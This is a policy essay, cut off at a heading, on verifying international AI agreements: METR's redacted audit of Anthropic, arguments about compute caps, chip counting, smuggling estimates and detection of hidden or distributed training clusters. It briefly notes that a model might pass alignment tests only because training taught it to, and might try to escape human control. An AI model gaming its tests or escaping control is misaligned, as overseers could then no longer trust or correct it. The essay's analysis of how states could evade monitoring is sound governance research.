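In the best test so far of deep outside access, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A speed limit would have to control this speedup, and outsiders can see little of it because the newest models are often used only inside the company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Answering one question about one willing company therefore took roughly half a person-year of work.

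Anthropic shared unusually sensitive material with METR. The METR summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. On 15 October, during the project, Anthropic announced a wider arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

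METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. As Bot Mutiny explains, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'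 are. On the public numbers alone, a sceptic could accept that progress had sped up but doubt that its rate had doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported that it had seen no such bottlenecks, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

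### What happens when the audited company can edit the audit

These terms were already better than earlier ones. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR could also freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

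The right to disclose redactions is essential. Without it, a reader would see a fairly weak public argument and not know that a stronger one existed. But it doesn't let anyone else check the evaluators' reasoning, which needed checking here because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas for a simple measurement they would only have had to trust its honesty.

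Even so, the access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Saying "roughly two" would have told readers more, although the public statement was not false.

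The evaluators also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful to have on record because a company that judges itself against its own threshold has an obvious reason to interpret that threshold in its own favor.

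The redactions are a worse problem for an audit between states. An American regulator could in principle read the full report, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it. China could not expect the same access. Anthropic cut the evidence to avoid helping other developers, and it would see a Chinese inspector as working for its competitors' government. If the inspector accepts the cuts, China has to trust an American non-profit's judgement about an American company. METR also worked largely from the company's own data and staff interviews. That is reasonable when the company wants to be understood, but a government hiding a training run would choose what to show the inspectors.

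Evaluators also may not have anything precise to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could show to be true or false. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. This is a serious problem for Amodei's fifth principle, because an agency can't require safety to keep up with capability unless it can measure both. The waiting period is easier to audit, since it depends on dates and usage records.

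### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to the source of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

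Others doubt that Anthropic is sincere about slowing AI. Earlier in 2026, when the company suggested a global mechanism for doing so, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". METR's findings gave this complaint some support. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentioned both the company's doubled speed and the calls for restraint in its headline.

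Legislation would, in principle, answer much of Karpf's objection by taking the decision away from the companies. Under Amodei's November outline, which didn't exist when Karpf wrote about the September essay, an agency could block Anthropic's next training run whether or not Anthropic agreed. But no such law is in force, so Anthropic still chooses its own waiting period, invites its own evaluators and can redact confidential evidence from their reports.

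Slowing everyone equally could benefit some companies more than others. In the September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to whichever company is ahead. Requiring safety to keep up with capability would also favour companies with large safety teams. But a company trying to write itself comfortable rules would probably not ask for Amodei's other proposals. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he told legislators that complying with it should not protect AI companies from being sued.

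## The case against international compute audits

The United States, whose companies lead the field, is also the most prominent opponent of international rules. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the country opposed attempts to control or stifle AI. Accounts of his wording differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would fit his speech to the UN in September, when he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also acknowledged risks, telling the Shenzhen meeting that AI had some bad elements that needed very careful management.

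IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports a fuller explanation that the administration gave in June. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. He proposed that free-market economies work together towards "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Neither man said much about verification, so the strongest version of their case has to be partly reconstructed.

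### Giving up a lead for a promise

Suppose American leaders believe that AI will decide which country is strongest. A treaty limiting training would require them to give up an advantage in return for China's promise not to exceed the limits in secret. If China cheats and nobody notices, the United States loses its lead and is no safer. American breaches would probably leak sooner than Chinese ones, because the American press is freer and employees can talk to it. The hardware checks are also unproven.

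Both governments seem to reason this way. Baker and colleagues quote an American legislator's fear of "ceding ground to China" and describe Beijing retreating from stricter safety proposals amid talk that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

The usual reply is that this is why states need verification, since reliable checks would let rivals be careful together. The checks could be imperfect as long as they caught a violation before it grew large enough to change who was ahead.

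However, this reply doesn't cover what happens when everyone complies. Under a fixed cap, the leader stops and the follower keeps going until it reaches the same limit. If MIRI's estimate is right and the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, a cap at the current frontier would erase the American lead in roughly that time, even with perfect inspection. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes would be better for the leader because both sides would keep moving, although the follower could still gain by copying. I think this is the best form of the argument from national advantage, and no monitoring device can solve the problem it raises. The lead may be worth less than it looks, though, either because nobody could control what the winner builds or because six months is too short to use.

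A related worry is who would write the rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's AI diplomacy as a threat in its own right. If this is right, the United States could lose influence through the new institution even while its models stayed ahead. But if the United States stayed away, others would write the rules without it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before September's UN meetings, and that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

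In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) describes the administration and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. But they have some company abroad. In *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia".

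### Rules that protect today's leaders

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, suspects something like regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees, in the calls for pacing. Responding to Amodei's September essay, he said that the companies could slow down on their own and should stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability (lawsuits over harm that products cause), rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

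The argument goes further than Sacks's suspicion of two companies. Getting approval takes lawyers, evaluators and safety staff, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a newcomer. Officials would also need the leading companies to explain the technology, so the official tests would probably resemble what those companies already do. If the companies are then allowed to coordinate how fast they improve their products, they have a legal way to restrain competition. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses AI companies of wanting an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel".

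Developers who publish their model weights can't monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so a rule that assumes continuing control would also put them at a disadvantage to companies that sell access through their own servers.

The effect on small competitors depends on the training threshold. MIRI values 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 32,000 chips needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $1 billion. Renting them for three months would cost much less, but a developer working at that scale can afford an auditor. At MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives 320 chips and about $10 million, so a threshold at that level would affect many more start-ups and universities. A high threshold largely answers the complaint about small competitors, but it would not stop the largest companies from shaping the tests.

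Among countries, the incumbents are the United States and China, and MIRI's draft gives both of them vetoes over limits that would apply to everyone. Hendrix reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wants a "coalition of the independents" to pool compute and build a shared open-source frontier model, so that its members don't become "vassals" of either superpower. A cap controlled by the two superpowers could make that model illegal.

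Baker and colleagues describe one possible remedy, a rule requiring states to share access to their best models internationally. Inspectors could check that the shared model was the one the owner had promised, and that it outperformed the owner's other models. Poorer countries would be able to use frontier AI but still wouldn't control it, so this would only partly satisfy Macron.

Liability is a reasonable tool against careless companies, and it can be used alongside audits. Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December, and the AI Act also gives regulators inspection powers. But liability normally works only after someone has been harmed, and only if a court can reach the defendant and the defendant can pay. A lawsuit in California, for example, would do nothing about a secret training run by a foreign government.

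Leaving companies alone can also serve incumbents, and the White House Accord is an example. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports or punish anyone. A company could more easily capture an auditor that answers to its board than one that answers to several governments.

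### A body that can see and stop everything

An inspectorate that accounts for every large cluster knows who is building what, and if it can also disable the chips, it decides who may continue. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN that state control over AI would give governments "the power to limit what others may create".

Inspectors could abuse their power for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe should work for any rule that can be expressed as a measurable property of a model, its code or its data, including users' questions and the answers they receive. One of the paper's examples is a rule that widely used models should respect individual rights and truthfulness, which developers could meet through training data and filters on users' requests. A censor could use the same methods to check that every large model refuses to discuss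 a banned subject. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie detectors, which might make interviews with staff more informative, would be open to abuse.

A president could easily use an inspectorate's information against a company he dislikes, and recent American conduct makes this worry more concrete. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This appears to be the export-control case in which Anthropic suspended two models. Roytburg adds that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. After Amodei's September essay, Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singled out Amodei by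 name.

But all of this happened without an international inspectorate. Governments already have much of the power that opponents fear, and a few companies have much of the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. A body that needs the consent of rival states could be harder to misuse than the power of one government acting alone, but the need for consent would mostly protect the rivals from each other. The United States and China could still agree to use the body against a third country, or each could ignore what the other did to its own citizens.

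### What delay would cost

Slowing AI progress would also harm people. Baker and colleagues, who favour research on verification, accept that AI could improve medicine, education and general prosperity. If it does, a delay would lead to the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived, though nobody could identify them. Trump told the UN he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

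He didn't estimate the loss, but a rough calculation is possible. Let B be the number of deaths that more advanced AI would prevent each year, d the length of the delay in years, and N the number of people alive. The delay costs about d × B lives. If it lowers the chance of human extinction by r, it saves r × N lives on average. Counting only people alive today, it is worth having when:

r > dB / N

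About 8.2 billion people are alive, and roughly 60 million die each year. The table shows how many percentage points a delay would have to take off the risk of extinction to break even. One column covers the case where AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and the other covers the extreme case where it would prevent all 60 million.

| Delay | 10 million deaths prevented a year | All 60 million prevented |
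|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 30 years | 3.7 | 22 |

Short delays are easy to justify for anyone who takes extinction at all seriously. A 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei suggests, would need to remove an extinction risk of only 3 in 10,000 on the more modest assumption. A halt lasting decades is harder to justify. A 30-year halt that removed all of MIRI's hypothetical 10% risk of extinction would pass the test in the first column but fail it in the second. Counting future generations would shift the balance heavily towards caution, because extinction would prevent their lives while a delay would only postpone their benefits. Counting benefits other than survival, such as higher incomes, would shift it the other way.

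The calculation also assumes that the delay does some good, which opponents dispute. In a UN speech quoted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report about the danger of passing 1.5 °C of warming. Even if the comparison were fair, mistakes about the climate would be weak evidence about AI. A UN scientific report released the week of the speech found a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm from AI. Someone who thinks the risk is far below one in 10,000 can still reject even a 90-day delay, but such a low estimate requires a lot of confidence.

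Most of the drawbacks come from the rule that audits enforce, and audits alone might cause little delay. Checking that a company had run its safety tests, for example, need not hold up its next model for long. MIRI's draft and Plan A would also let people go on using existing models during a halt, which would keep some of the benefits of AI.

Verification might even make some existing export restrictions unnecessary. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues point out that this blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If an exporter could check what its customers did with the chips, it could sell more of them without weakening protection. For now, the restrictions are growing. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that, days before the Shenzhen speech,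 the US moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

### How far safeguards help

Baker and colleagues concede that careless verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They propose four main safeguards:

- Inspectors would oversee only large-scale compute, perhaps starting at hundreds of thousands of chips.
- Confidential analysis of models, data and code would protect personal information as well as trade secrets.
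- Both sides would vet the network taps and sensors thoroughly and restrict what they could do.
- Where a device could also enforce the rules, several parties would have to approve any enforcement.

The limit on scale protects hobbyists and most small companies, but it is mainly legal. Baker and colleagues say that security features in chips and network taps might also allow checks on small deployments, because they can reveal everything a chip runs. A later government could therefore lower the threshold without new technology. It would also have a plausible excuse, since better algorithms let smaller clusters train more capable models.

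Confidential analysis would ease much of the fear that inspections are a cover for theft, if rivals could trust the equipment. It would not stop an abusive rule, because an inspector can confirm that a model complies with censorship requirements without seeing the weights. None of the four safeguards would preserve the leader's advantage under a fixed cap or stop large companies from influencing the tests.

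Requiring several parties to approve enforcement is the most direct protection against abuse, but it makes the national-advantage problem worse. If China must consent before anyone can act against it, an American president has less reason to trust the agreement. Requiring joint approval for punishment but not for sharing information could reduce this conflict. Every party would receive the inspectors' findings at the same time, and a country that vetoed a joint response could not stop the others from leaving the agreement or resuming their own training.

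## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

All of these safeguards depend on inspectors knowing where the large clusters are. To find one that a state hasn't declared, a verifier can search for the site directly, or it can work out how many AI chips exist and check whether the declared sites contain them all. Counting chips looks more reliable, mainly because few companies can make them.

### Counting chips from the factory

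Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines in its chip factories, known as fabs, which produce nearly all advanced AI processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative at comparable scale. Companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro then build the chips into servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through distributors.

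Every step leaves records that an inspector can compare. Each model of chip needs a fixed amount of memory and one pass through packaging, so the memory makers' deliveries, TSMC's output and the server builders' purchases should all imply roughly the same number of chips. The inspector then subtracts what has a known location:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped − chips in storage or transit

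*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a registry to the accounts nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, and describes it as feasible in the near term.

Outsiders can make a rough count of AI chips from public information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. It then uses prices and Nvidia's comments on its sales to estimate how many chips of each type the company sold. From Epoch's data, *How to Catch a GPU* gives a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. It expects that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for about thirty training runs of 32,000 chips each.

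The public count can also be wrong by about that much. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed around a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of its total, after finding that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026.

An inspectorate with access to factory records should do much better, at least for new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20, and a secret fab that could compete with them would be too large and complex to build unnoticed today. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Chips already in circulation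 will also become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, today's chips would make up about 40% of the world's compute in a year and 16% in two. But a secret project needs only enough chips for one training run, which doesn't require a large share of the world's compute.

Chinese chip production is harder to count because a rival might not be allowed into the fabs. A verifier who knows the supply of high-bandwidth memory can still put an upper limit on output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough of this memory. The limit is loose because Huawei also uses stockpiled and smuggled memory, and it will rise as Chinese memory makers expand.

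### What smuggling shows about the paper trail

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

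Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that comes from one indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and most of the allegations had not been proved in court. Epoch then guessed what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess was 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, and gave 700,000.

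Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) had searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for restricted chips and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s from data it called patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

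Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large is worth investigating, although trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit.

These numbers are discouraging for an arms-control system. The central estimate is about twenty times the 32,000 chips in the example run. It is also around 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, twice the 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. Missing only 1.5% seems to require either China's help in finding smuggled chips or enough well-documented new chips to make the smuggled ones a negligible share of the total.

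Chips hidden from Washington may be known to Beijing, and they may be spread across many sites. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, and one vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If China joined an agreement, its government could order the owners to register, but the verifier would still have to decide whether to believe the resulting list.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors check exports more closely by picking chips at random and following each one through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving site's records. Following every chip would be unworkable because so many resellers and jurisdictions are involved.

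### Ten methods of detection

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for unauthorised training or data centres, grouped by how much cooperation each requires.

| What it requires | Method | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Remote sensing | Data centres and fabs, from their appearance and heat |
| No access | Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites or projects |
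| No access | Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster |
| No access | Customs data | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need |
| No access | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual hardware purchases |
| The host's consent | Data-centre inspections | The number and type of chips and, if the chips keep logs, their activity |
| The host's consent | Fab inspections | How many chips a plant can make, and whether they have required features |
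| The host's consent | Developer inspections | Unauthorised code, missing safeguards and staff concerns |
| Rules for chipmakers | Chip location tracking | Chips that have left their declared site |
| Rules for chipmakers | Chip-based reporting | Chips linked together or used in forbidden ways |

States already use most of the methods in the first group for other purposes. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, for example, checks what happens to exported weapons. Energy monitoring is the exception. Economists use power data to test official growth figures, but few people have applied it to AI data centres. These methods can find big installations, but they reveal little about the software running inside. A government that builds its own chips also leaves fewer customs records.

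Inspections reveal much more, but the suspected country has to let inspectors in and may use the delay to hide things. The last two methods need further hardware research and would mostly cover new chips. Nvidia set a modest commercial precedent for chip-based reporting when it sold graphics cards that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

### Inspectors at declared sites

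Scher and Thiergart describe an inspection scheme that needs no new technology. Each country reports where its AI chips are and who owns them, and updates the registry whenever chips change hands. Inspectors visit the sites, check a random sample of chips against their unique identifiers and look for signs of tampering. They also install cameras, and everything entering or leaving passes through jointly monitored gates, as at some missile sites under the START I treaty. Scher and Thiergart thought states could have the registry running in less than a year and the monitored gates within two. Concentrating chips in fewer buildings, as MIRI's draft requires, would make inspection easier.

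A random sample works well because it doesn't have to be large. If a fraction f of the chips on the list are absent, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 3,200 chips are missing from a site that declared 32,000, inspectors need just 29 random checks for a 95% chance of noticing. If only 320 are missing, still enough for a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, they need about 300 checks for the same chance. The cameras and gates are there because the sample covers only the day of the visit. Without them, the owner could move chips between sites so that they were in place when the inspectors arrived.

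Scher and Thiergart's higher-tech alternative would let a chip report its location. Servers around the world would send it signals and time the replies, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought new chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away. Attaching a separate tamper-proof processor to existing chips might be quicker, but installing it would require knowing where those chips are.

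Neither approach finds undeclared chips. Counting the chips at declared sites shows only how many are missing, and someone then has to search for them.

### What satellites and power meters can see

Large data centres are easy to find. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites housing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure probably understates what could be found, because Epoch was cataloguing only the biggest facilities, and an intelligence agency would have better images and more staff.

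Cooling equipment is the main sign of a hidden data centre. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. The table combines the survey's findings with the 40% utilisation assumed in earlier examples.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer might notice | FLOP in a year |
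|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 1.3×10^27 |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the building's size | 1.3×10^26 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3×10^25 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A shipping container with no noticeable external cooling | 1.3×10^24 |

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single open analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Satellites are therefore reasonably well suited to checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but with little margin, because the smallest cluster they reliably detect could pass that limit in under ten months. They are nearly useless for checking MIRI's cap of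 10^24 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in three days and a container of 100 chips within a year.

Power data is similarly limited, because small data centres use no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, few enough to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use that much electricity. According to the Scher and Thiergart report, 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The report also estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the same computation would need half the power after about 18 months.

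Electricity records can still help narrow a search, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that governments can share them more easily than secret intelligence. It suggests that inspectors might, for example, visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that, under an agreement in force, inspectors would very probably know of the large clusters but could miss small secret ones. Researchers at a small site might not train a frontier model, but they could develop better training methods there.

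### People who might talk

Secret sites need people to buy, install and maintain the hardware, and any of them could reveal the site. Governments can encourage this with rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' cash earned $83 million. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

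Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state violators but gives them a low rating against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach or protect people inside a government project. The state can also watch its employees and cut off their contact with outsiders.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that inspectors interview staff in person at regular intervals. If everyone has to attend, a whistleblower doesn't stand out by asking for a meeting. But inspectors can interview only the staff they know about, so the interviews would work best at declared companies whose employees might have heard of a secret project or noticed colleagues leaving for one.

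National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect's permission, but that evidence is hard to use in public. Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify it, and an agency that reveals how it knows something may lose the source. A sensible use of a secret tip is to decide where to send inspectors, who can then collect evidence that every party can see.

Larger projects are more likely to be exposed, and the sampling formula shows roughly how fast the risk grows with the number of insiders. If each insider independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 100 insiders and 63% with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a government would choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. For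 example, an electrician who wires a building may never learn what it is for.

Using fewer chips for longer would make a hidden project harder to see from above, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the expected number of leaks. If the project used half as many chips and half as many staff for twice as long, the total number of person-years would stay the same, and so would the expected number of leaks.

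### Training spread over many small sites

A cheat could also divide the chips among many buildings, each too small to attract attention. Communication used to be the obstacle, because chips in ordinary training exchange results at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that doing this naively over typical internet connections would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine compressed summaries of what changed.

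The largest published run of this kind, according to Rahman, is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP to train. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that it had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Agora* (2026) reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, with 330 contributors who mostly used consumer chips. By the 6ND formula, that run took about 2.6×10^22 FLOP.

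Both runs are far from the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute that MIRI's treaty would allow and less than 0.5% of California's threshold. Neither project was trying to hide, so they show that the training method works, but not that anyone could keep it secret.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a simulation to estimate how much further the method could go. In the simulation, a determined developer using only sites below the registration limit in MIRI's own draft could exceed 10^24 FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware, and 10^26 FLOP with about $3.8 billion, within two years. This is a serious problem for the limit, which MIRI chose on the assumption that a single unregistered cluster would be too slow to matter.

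The larger projects would be wasteful. At 10^25 FLOP, splitting up the hardware roughly triples its cost, and at 10^26 the model would be only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2×10^25. The figures at the top of the range are also very uncertain, because the simulation extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger than those in the experiments behind its main efficiency estimates. The result for MIRI's cap is much more certain, because Covenant-72B has already come within about a factor of two of that cap.

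Spreading a project's chips across hundreds of sites hides them from satellites and power meters, and Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective. But this also makes the project less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a gap in the chip count becomes easier to notice. Hundreds of sites also need more installers and maintenance workers than one data centre would, and they create more leases and purchases for financial investigators to find. A private company would struggle to spend billions this way unnoticed, but a government could hide the money more easily.

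Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, this would raise the cost of cheating by about half, and a developer evading the rules would need around five times as many sites to train an equally good model. He also advises inspectors who find one site to wait until they can visit all the suspected sites at once, because training runs that use the newest methods can continue after losing some of their sites.

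## Can a declared training run be checked by repeating parts of it?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what was run on them. The main proposal for checking declared training is re-execution, in which the developer keeps a detailed record of the run and the verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the results match the record.

Repeating the whole run would be more thorough but far too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined.

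### The procedure

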